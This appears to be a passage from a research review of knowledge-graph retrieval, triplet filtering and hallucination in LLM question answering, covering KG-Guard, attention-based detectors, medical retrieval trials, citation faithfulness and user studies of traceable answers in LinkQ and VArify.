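| Abstention rate when no right answer was there | 39.1 | 55.4 | 39.6 |
| Abstention rate when a right answer was there | 3.6 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
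| Wrong share of returned answers when a right answer was there | 38.7 | 42.4 | 42.5 |

The study labels every returned node that is not in the benchmark's answer key as a hallucination. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model picks Sydney from the subgraph, Sydney counts as a hallucination, even though it is a real city and the graph may describe it correctly. The measure is therefore the share of wrong answers. It doesn't separate guesses from misread triplets, and it also counts correct answers that the key omits.

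Limiting the candidates prevented the model from inventing entities, but 49% of the nodes it returned on WebQSP and 72% on CWQ and PUGG were still wrong, excluding abstentions. These shares vary with the model. With two smaller models, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT OSS 20B, most of the nodes returned for WebQSP's validation questions were correct.

Many of the errors occurred because the subgraph contained no right answer, which was the case for 37% of WebQSP questions, 60% of CWQ questions and 52% of PUGG questions. The model abstained on some of these and returned a wrong answer on the rest, which make up 23%, 27% and 32% of all questions. If the last row of the table counts individual nodes, as the first three do, these wrong answers account for about a third of the wrong nodes on WebQSP and about 70% on the other two sets. A triplet filter that removes every right answer would create the same problem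 for a model that has to choose from the remaining candidates.

The abstention rates also suggest that better retrieval may reduce wrong answers much less than it increases right ones. Take round figures close to those for PUGG and treat them as rates per question. When a right answer is among the candidates, the model is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time. When there is none, it is wrong 60% of the time and abstains 40% of the time. Now suppose that a filter raises the share of questions with a right answer among the candidates from 46% to 72%, about the gain that AF-Retriever achieved on a sample of medical questions:

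| Share of all questions (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | 43 |
| Wrong | 51 | 46 |
| Abstained | 22 | 11 |

Right answers increase by about 16 points, but wrong answers fall by only about 5, because many of the new right answers replace abstentions. The rates come from a different system and dataset, so the size of the effect is only illustrative. A model that abstained more often when the evidence was missing would give fewer wrong answers even without the filter, and the filter might not reduce them.

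### Connected subgraphs and similarity search

Sawczyn and colleagues also repeated the experiment with embedding retrieval. This version kept the 100 triplets most similar to the question, whether or not they were connected. The paper doesn't list the share of wrong nodes for it, but one of the baselines makes the share easy to calculate. That baseline labels every node as a hallucination, so it has perfect recall and its precision equals the share of wrong nodes, $p$. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, is

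$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

| Wrong share of returned nodes (%) | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected subgraph | 49.1 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| 100 most similar triplets | 52.3 | 74.7 | 74.1 |

The share of wrong nodes was 2.5 to 3.2 points lower with the connected subgraphs. The answering model, the prompt method and the questions were the same in both versions, so this is a fairly close comparison of graph-based selection with pure embedding retrieval. But the amount of evidence differed, since the connected subgraphs for WebQSP and CWQ had only about 20 triplets on average. The model may also have abstained more often with one method, which would change the share. Each version was run only once, so a difference of this size could partly be due to chance, particularly on PUGG, the smallest set.

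### Sending wrong answers back to the model

KG-Guard is a small neural network that checks for wrong answers after the language model has responded. It adds a node for the question to the subgraph, connects it to the entities named in the question, and marks the proposed answers. The network passes information along the edges, so each answer's representation reflects the nodes around it, and then classifies each answer as correct or hallucinated. It is trained on labeled answers that the same question-answering system gave earlier.

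On WebQSP, KG-Guard caught 81% of the wrong nodes, and 85% of its flags were correct. GPT-5-mini, which judged the same answers from the subgraph in text form, was equally precise but caught only 42% to 45% of the wrong nodes. Studies that rely on a language model to count hallucinations may therefore undercount them substantially. On PUGG, however, KG-Guard's published scores imply that it flagged more than half of the correct nodes as wrong.

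To correct the answers, the system prompts Llama-4-Scout again with the question, the subgraph and the flagged nodes. It repeats this until KG-Guard flags nothing or five rounds have passed. F1 rose from 59.5% to 72.5% on WebQSP, from 57.2% to 71.7% on CWQ and from 53.1% to 67.2% on PUGG. The share of questions with exactly the right set of answers rose by about 17 points on each dataset. Most of the improvement came in the first round. Precision rose more than recall, so the method worked mainly by removing wrong nodes.

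After correction, recall on CWQ was 72.2%, although only 39.9% of the questions had a right answer in the subgraph and the correction step can't add nodes to it. The evaluation must therefore have left out some of the unanswerable questions or given credit for abstaining on them. If abstentions earned credit, part of the gain may have come from the model replacing wrong answers with "unknown", which would reduce hallucination without giving users more right answers.

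### Hallucination with the evidence present

Better retrieval can't correct a model that has the right fact in its input and still answers incorrectly. Li, Han and colleagues (2025) examined such cases in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*. They used questions about films that require only one edge of the knowledge graph to answer, and gave Llama-2-7B, an older small model, 20 triplets for each question. These triplets always included the shortest path between the entity in the question and the right answer. An answer counted as hallucinated if it neither matched the answer key nor shared enough words with it.

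Two measures describe what happened inside the model. Path Reliance Degree (PRD) compares the attention that the model gives to tokens on the shortest path with the attention it gives to all other tokens. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which distribute attention separately. For one answer token and one head, let $\alpha_S$ be the share of attention on the path and $\alpha_{\bar S}$ the share elsewhere. PRD is the average difference over all answer tokens, heads and layers:

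$$\text{PRD}=\text{average of }(\alpha_S-\alpha_{\bar S})$$

A value of 1 means that all attention is on the path, and −1 means that none is.

Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) measures whether the model's internal representation of its answer resembles the facts it received. For each of the $T$ answer tokens, the program takes the representation $h_t$ from one of the last layers and finds the most similar triplet embedding $g_i$ among the path and related triplets. SAS is the average of these similarities:

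$$\text{SAS}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\cos(h_t,g_i)$$

Li and colleagues split 5,000 answers at the median of each measure. The hallucination rates were:

| | High SAS | Low SAS |
|---|---|---|
| High PRD | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Low PRD | 5.0% | 22.2% |

Roughly one answer in ten was wrong even though the triplets in the prompt always led to the right one. Hallucinated answers had lower SAS on average, by a moderate 0.6 standard deviations. The difference in PRD was much smaller, at 0.18 standard deviations, and its direction depended on SAS. Heavy attention to the path went with more errors among well-aligned answers but fewer among poorly aligned ones. These correlations give little support to the idea that focusing on the shortest path generally causes hallucination, and they can't establish a cause in any case.

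The measures are also of limited use as a practical warning system, because the experiment used the correct answer to find the shortest path, and a deployed system wouldn't have that answer. Li and colleagues combined PRD and SAS in a detector with an AUC of 0.66 for Llama-2-7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding simple features of the text, such as its length and the number of commas, raised the AUC to 0.83, so much of the detector's performance came from these features.

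Qwen2.5-7B seems to have hallucinated less often than the older Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues also tested detectors that did no better than chance, and the precision of such a detector should be close to the share of hallucinated answers. That precision was about 13% for Llama-2-7B and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B on the test questions. Current models may do better still on questions this simple. In KG-Guard's experiments, about 40% of returned answers were wrong even when the subgraph contained a right one, which suggests that choosing from the evidence remains difficult when the questions are harder.

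### Trials that compare graph and vector retrieval

Several studies, many of them medical, compare graph and vector retrieval more directly. None of them changes only the filter.

*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* has one of the strongest designs. Experts wrote 250 questions that patients might ask after surgery, including 20 that signaled an emergency and 30 outside the system's scope. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question three times, using a different retrieval method over the same material each time. Three clinicians rated all 750 answers without knowing which system had produced them. By majority vote, they judged 96.8% of the answers accurate with hybrid graph and vector retrieval, 94.8% with vector retrieval alone and 56.0% with graph retrieval alone.

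The hybrid led vector retrieval by only five questions, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Even a larger lead would not have shown that the graph was responsible, because the hybrid also expanded the query, searched a second time and could fall back on ordinary vector retrieval. The main outcome was accuracy, not hallucination.

*Graph retrieval augmented large language models*, a study of rare genetic diseases, comes closer to testing a triplet filter. It used eight language models to compare three versions of a system. In the first, a language model writes Cypher queries, as in AF-Retriever. In the second, a program retrieves from the graph by embedding similarity. The third has no retrieval. The study measured domain knowledge, diagnosis and the consistency of repeated answers. These outcomes are related to hallucination, but none is a count of unsupported claims.

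Other comparisons, which also measured accuracy or answer quality, found little benefit from a graph. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), which uses questions about hospital records, adding retrieval raised accuracy by 30.2 points, but switching from flat to graph-structured retrieval lowered it by 2.0 points. *Enhancing LLMs with Context-Specific Knowledge for Mitigating Misinformation in SMEs* (2026) compared vector and graph retrieval on a small set of documents for Australian businesses. Vector retrieval gave more relevant and complete answers, probably because the documents contained few relations for a graph to use.

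The model's existing knowledge may explain part of this pattern. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested simple triplet retrieval and Cypher queries written by a language model on PrimeKG, a public medical graph. Neither changed accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by more than 3.4 points. With an artificial graph of facts that no model could have learned in training, the same system raised accuracy from chance to nearly 100%. A graph is therefore most likely to reduce hallucination on private, new or obscure facts, where a model without retrieval would have to guess or abstain.

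The studies that do report hallucination have a different limitation. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) compared a system based on clinical guidelines with no retrieval. Two clinicians rated the answers without knowing their source and found that the system controlled hallucination significantly better. On 60 questions, it also reduced the share of answers that omitted required knowledge from 17–28% to 7–10%, depending on the language model.

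Ordinary retrieval, without any graph, can greatly reduce hallucination compared with using no retrieval. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* tested ChatGPT during consultations before medical procedures. Physicians found hallucinations in 15 of 39 answers without retrieval and in 5 of 52 with retrieval from a document of frequently asked questions. Four of those five answers concerned matters that the document didn't cover. A graph system therefore has to outperform ordinary retrieval before the improvement can be attributed to the graph.

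*ReGraM* (2026) is closer to filtering first, since it narrows a medical graph to a relevant region before the language model reasons over it. Its average inconsistency score, which a language model assigns, fell from 46.2 to 26.4, with the largest reductions on questions that need several steps. But the system also includes a reviewer that removes unsupported steps, so the narrowing may account for only part of the reduction. The question category with the highest graph coverage still had a fairly high inconsistency score, so more coverage did not always help.

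A trial comparing graph and vector retrieval can reach opposite conclusions depending on what the judge counts as evidence. *BEACON-SP* (2026) compared the two on records for assessing suicide risk. When the judge checked every claim against the plain patient record, vector retrieval had the better grounding scores, partly because the judge treated concepts that appeared only in the graph as unsupported. When the judge also counted what each system had retrieved as evidence for that system's answers, the graph system did better. The second method is fairer to the graph but more lenient, because a wrong fact in the graph would count as support. Answer keys can also be unreliable. A physician who checked 120 *ClinicalBench* questions found defects in 56% of the reference answers, although that physician had also designed the system under test.

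## Case studies: can people trace and check the answers?

A triplet filter leaves a longer record than a similarity search. The record is useful only if it reflects what produced the answer and people can find mistakes in it. Neither triplet-filter paper tests this, so most of the evidence comes from related systems.

### What one question leaves behind

In AF-Retriever's worked example, a user wants molecular biology research that "a Miami uni" produced in 2015. The similarity search ranks "Biodiversity in Miami" first. Pure embedding retrieval would log a list of papers with one score each. A reader can open the top paper and decide whether it fits, but the score doesn't show whether the place name, the topic or the year put it there.

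AF-Retriever produces much more material along the way. For its first result, "RNA Transcription", a developer could save the following:

| Step | What the log can contain | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the query | The Cypher query and its three triplets | Whether they match the question |
| Matching names | The institutions closest to "Miami uni" | Whether the user meant one of them |
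| Filtering | The paper's author, institution and field of study | Whether the graph contains these edges |
| Ranking by similarity | One score per paper | Nothing about separate conditions |
| Merging the lists | A label for the graph, the similarity search or both | Which search found the paper |
| Reranking in pairs | The winner of each comparison | The order, but not the reasons for it |

The filter makes an answer easier to trace because the user can check the query, the names and the edges behind it. For example, if the user meant Miami University but the paper's author works at the University of Miami, the user can see the mistake without reading the paper. Showing this takes some extra work. The filter keeps only a set of possible nodes for each variable, so the developer has to look up the edges again to find which author connects the paper to which university.

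The record is much less informative once similarity ranking begins, and a paper from the unfiltered places has no matching edges.

GRASP has the same limit despite its more detailed log. Its entity table lists the possible matches for each name, with their similarity and number of edges, so a reader can see which alternatives were considered. But the final ranking also depends on the text branch and a trained reranker, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic explanation of why a given result ranks first.

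### Did the recorded edges cause the answer?

A paper can pass the filter but rank first for another reason. Suppose "RNA Transcription" is also one of the papers most similar to the Miami question. Without the edge to its field of study, the paper could still reach the reranker through an unfiltered place and come first. The path in the log would then be genuine but would have had no effect on the result.

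This is less likely in 4StepFocus, which always ranks unsupported candidates below those that passed. "RNA Transcription" would drop from first place if it lost the edge and at least one other paper had passed. Boer and colleagues let unfiltered candidates compete in AF-Retriever, which weakened the connection between the recorded edges and the final answer.

A developer can test that connection by changing part of the evidence and running the system again, as in *XGRAG*. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) can also remove whole sections of a path, and it uses metadata from the graph's construction to link the influential parts back to their sources.

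*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on TxGNN, a neural network that predicts which drugs might treat a disease. An explanation module gives each edge of a medical knowledge graph an importance score from 0 to 1. On average, 14.9% of edges scored above 0.5. With only those edges, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) fell only slightly, from 0.890 to 0.886. With only the remaining 85.1%, it fell to 0.628. TxGNN's predictions therefore depend mostly on the high-scoring edges. A language model's answers are harder to explain this way because the model may have learned them in training.

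An older experiment found that some models barely depended on the content of their knowledge graph. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained question-answering models with a graph of everyday knowledge, then altered all its edges. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, one model scored 62.0% without a graph, 68.0% with the original graph, and 67.6% after a program replaced the graph's relations with implausible ones. On CommonsenseQA, the same change lowered the score from 57.2% to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.4% without a graph, so the result depends on the test.

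Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that this model gave the most attention on questions it had answered correctly. With the original graph, the paths' average relevance rating was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the raters agreed only slightly. These models predate current language models and process the graph through a neural network. A strict triplet filter can't ignore a changed relation in the same way, because its lookup would return different candidates. But a language model that writes an answer from the filtered facts could ignore those facts.

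Accuracy scores may not show whether answers can be traced to evidence. In *OntoKG-EQ* (2026), Ahmad and Khan found that removing graph retrieval preserved accuracy as measured by word overlap but eliminated all traceable evidence.

### Citations to passages

Pure embedding retrieval has a related problem when a language model cites the passages it received. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then copied four words of this answer to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon passage, even though the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

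Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, chose its citation because of planted words for 14%, 15% and 9% of claims on three question sets with Wikipedia passages, and for 3% on a set with web passages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None cited clearly more faithfully than the original model, and the study would probably have detected a difference of about seven points.

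These rates are far below the highest rate Wallat and colleagues reported, 57%, but they used a larger model and did not subtract the citations that an altered passage would have received anyway. Khan and Bhuyan found that this subtraction can matter a great deal. When they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. It did so every time without the planted words, so the high rate came from the choice of passage.

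When a citation moves from one source to another, that is evidence that matching words can affect which source the model cites, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the source it originally cited. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether it did, and instead studies the components inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that produce citations.

A triplet filter therefore improves traceability only for the lookup itself. It takes a further test to show that a recorded path or a cited passage caused the final answer.

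### LinkQ: answers that have to come from a query

LinkQ is a useful case because its results come directly from a graph query, with no similarity ranking or unfiltered candidates added afterwards. A language model first clarifies the question with the user, then searches the graph for the relevant entities and relations and writes a query in SPARQL, another language for searching graphs. The user runs the query and receives a table of results with a summary by the language model. The user can inspect everything up to the table, but the summary can still contain errors.

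Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations with Knowledge Graphs*, tested LinkQ on 120 questions about Wikidata, a large general knowledge graph, with 24 questions of each type. The figures are the percentage answered correctly:

| Type | Example | LinkQ | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Has LeBron James or Steph Curry won more NBA season MVP awards? | 91.7 | 20.8 |
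| Yes/no | Was John Adams the second US president? | 87.5 | 54.2 |
| Generic | When did Marie Curie win the chemistry Nobel? | 79.2 | 33.3 |
| Multi-hop | Where was the 2002 literature laureate born? | 75.0 | 16.7 |
| Intersection | Which New Kids on the Block member is Mark Wahlberg's brother? | 54.2 | 12.5 |

Overall, LinkQ answered 93 questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 33. LinkQ also ran on GPT-4, and both had to write a graph query rather than reply from memory, but GPT-4 alone didn't have LinkQ's help in finding the entities and relations. The test therefore shows that looking up the graph's contents improves query writing, but it doesn't measure how much a graph reduces hallucination.

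The scoring was also generous, because a question counted as correct if at least one of three attempts was right. Someone who flipped a coin three times for each yes/no question would be right at least once on 87.5% of them, the same as LinkQ's score. LinkQ's yes/no result is therefore weak evidence of skill, though it doesn't show that LinkQ was guessing.

Intersection questions are the closest to triplet filtering because the answer must meet at least two conditions. LinkQ did worst on these, scoring 54%, though with only 24 questions that score is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Still, a complete and readable query was often wrong on the kind of question a triplet filter is meant to handle.

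### Two cybersecurity experts

Li and colleagues also demonstrated LinkQ to two cybersecurity experts who use BRON, a graph that connects groups of attackers, their techniques and known software weaknesses. The experts asked for a list of attacker groups, then for the techniques of one group, and finally for the five most common techniques across all groups. LinkQ answered all three questions, and the experts were surprised that it could answer the last one.

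It never invented query results during the session, but it sometimes reported that the graph had no relevant data when it did, usually because the language model had not explored the graph enough to write the right query. The experts knew BRON well and could often correct the query by naming the right relationships. A user without that knowledge would have had little reason to doubt the reply.

The demonstration with two experts shows that such false negatives occur and that a knowledgeable person can sometimes repair them. Two experts are too few to estimate how often users would notice the problem. The demonstration also had no comparison interface, so it can't show whether the visible query made the experts better at checking.

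If the same failure occurred in AF-Retriever, the user would see plausible results instead of an empty table, because similarity search fills all 20 places when no candidate passes the filter. Only the source labels would show that none of the results came from the graph.

### Readable queries and misplaced trust

A larger study found that a visible query can make people trust a wrong answer. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) watched 14 practitioners think aloud while using LinkQ with Wikidata and BRON. The researchers chose some questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong, and warned the participants that it would make mistakes.

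The interface showed the query as text and as a diagram, listed the matched entities with descriptions, and displayed the current stage of the process. The eight participants who were experts on knowledge graphs inspected the queries carefully. If the structure looked as they expected, they generally believed the answer, sometimes wrongly. Before running the query, one was certain that the answer would be correct. Participants with little knowledge of graphs almost never looked at the query before running it.

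Some participants invented reasons to accept LinkQ's errors. One participant received the answer that *Gladiator* had won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 2023. The participant knew the film was old but suggested that the award might have gone to its sequel. When LinkQ wrongly found no vulnerabilities for Google Chrome, another participant reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none.

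Some participants made better checks by looking beyond the query. Seven followed links from the results to the entities' pages. For a question about the birthplace of the 2019 Wimbledon champion, they confirmed on Novak Djokovic's pages that he had won and then checked where he was born. Five compared the answer with related facts in the graph. Four accepted answers without any further check, and did so more often with BRON, which most participants had not used before.

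Li and colleagues suspect that the diagram of the current stage, which participants liked best, contributed most to the excessive trust. The study had no version without the diagrams, so it can't confirm this. It also doesn't report how often participants accepted wrong answers.

One participant wanted to see all the entities named "Poseidon" that the language model had chosen from. AF-Retriever's ranked matches and GRASP's entity table could supply this list. The list would be more useful than a diagram of the chosen query, because a query can have the right structure and still start from the wrong entity.

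### Finding planted and natural errors

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check answers drawn from FoodAtlas, a graph that connects foods, chemicals and diseases. In the first of two studies, five graduate students used a chat window next to tables of the matched entities and retrieved triplets. The researchers planted errors by sometimes choosing a worse match for a name, reversing positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases, and shuffling which intermediate answer belonged to which part of the question.

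The students usually read the answer first and then searched the tables for matching words. One felt the answer "looked right" after checking a few entries, and another skipped the check when the answer was as expected. The students had trouble following a chain from food to chemical to disease across separate rows and tracing a wrong relationship back to a wrong name match. A log of triplets can therefore contain the evidence of an error in a form that people don't use.

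Lee and colleagues then built VArify, which summarizes the retrieved evidence before revealing the answer and displays the triplets as a connected graph. Users can open the source sentence for an edge, change a name match and rerun the question. Six people with food-science experience tried it, this time without planted errors.

One participant noticed that a question about heart disease had returned very little, and found that the program had matched the term to "pulmonary heart disease". Choosing "heart diseases" instead brought back more relevant facts. The same participant doubted that blueberries contain curcumin and opened the source, which described researchers injecting curcumin into blueberries. Rerunning a triplet lookup would have confirmed the claim because the edge was in the graph, and only the source sentence showed that it was probably wrong.

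In both cases, the participant already knew enough to be suspicious. Lee and colleagues point out that VArify doesn't warn users when the results are missing relevant information they don't know about. A triplet filter causes the same problem whenever it removes a correct answer that the user has never heard of. The log can show why the filter removed the answer, but only if the user asks about it.

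With the new design, one participant found the delayed answer confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the checkbox that reveals it. Lee and colleagues did not measure how many errors people found or how long they took in either study.

### Measured effects on checking

In the TxGNN study, Huang and colleagues asked 12 clinicians, clinical researchers and pharmacists to judge 16 predicted drug uses, 12 of which were correct. Seeing the graph paths behind the predictions raised the experts' accuracy by 46% and their confidence by 49%, but it also slowed them down.

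This is the best evidence here that graph paths can help people judge a system's output, but it doesn't show that they help people catch errors. Anyone who accepted all 16 predictions would have scored 75%, so accuracy could rise just because people who saw the paths accepted more of the correct predictions. The task also involved predicting new uses for drugs, not checking answers to factual questions.

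The evidence on retrieved passages is mostly about how useful people find them. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested BLIP, a system that selects parts of a document to support a language model's answer. Eight people compared its selections with passages from ordinary RAG and with no evidence. They judged that BLIP gave the right amount of information 82% of the time, much more often than the RAG passages did. When the evidence was missing or insufficient, they often went back to keyword search. One complained that a selection looked like a search result and did not explain the answer.

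Some papers claim interpretability without testing it. For example, *Interpretable Question Answering with Knowledge Graphs* (Aneja, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) evaluates only whether the answers are correct.

No published trial appears to compare how well people detect errors using a triplet filter's record with how well they do using retrieved passages. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), a study of mathematics explanations, offers a suitable design. It randomly assigned students to one of four formats, including an interactive graph, and had each student review ten explanations. The analysis covered 125 participants and recorded accuracy and time. A similar trial of a triplet filter would need enough wrong answers to show whether people were checking answers better or just trusting them more.
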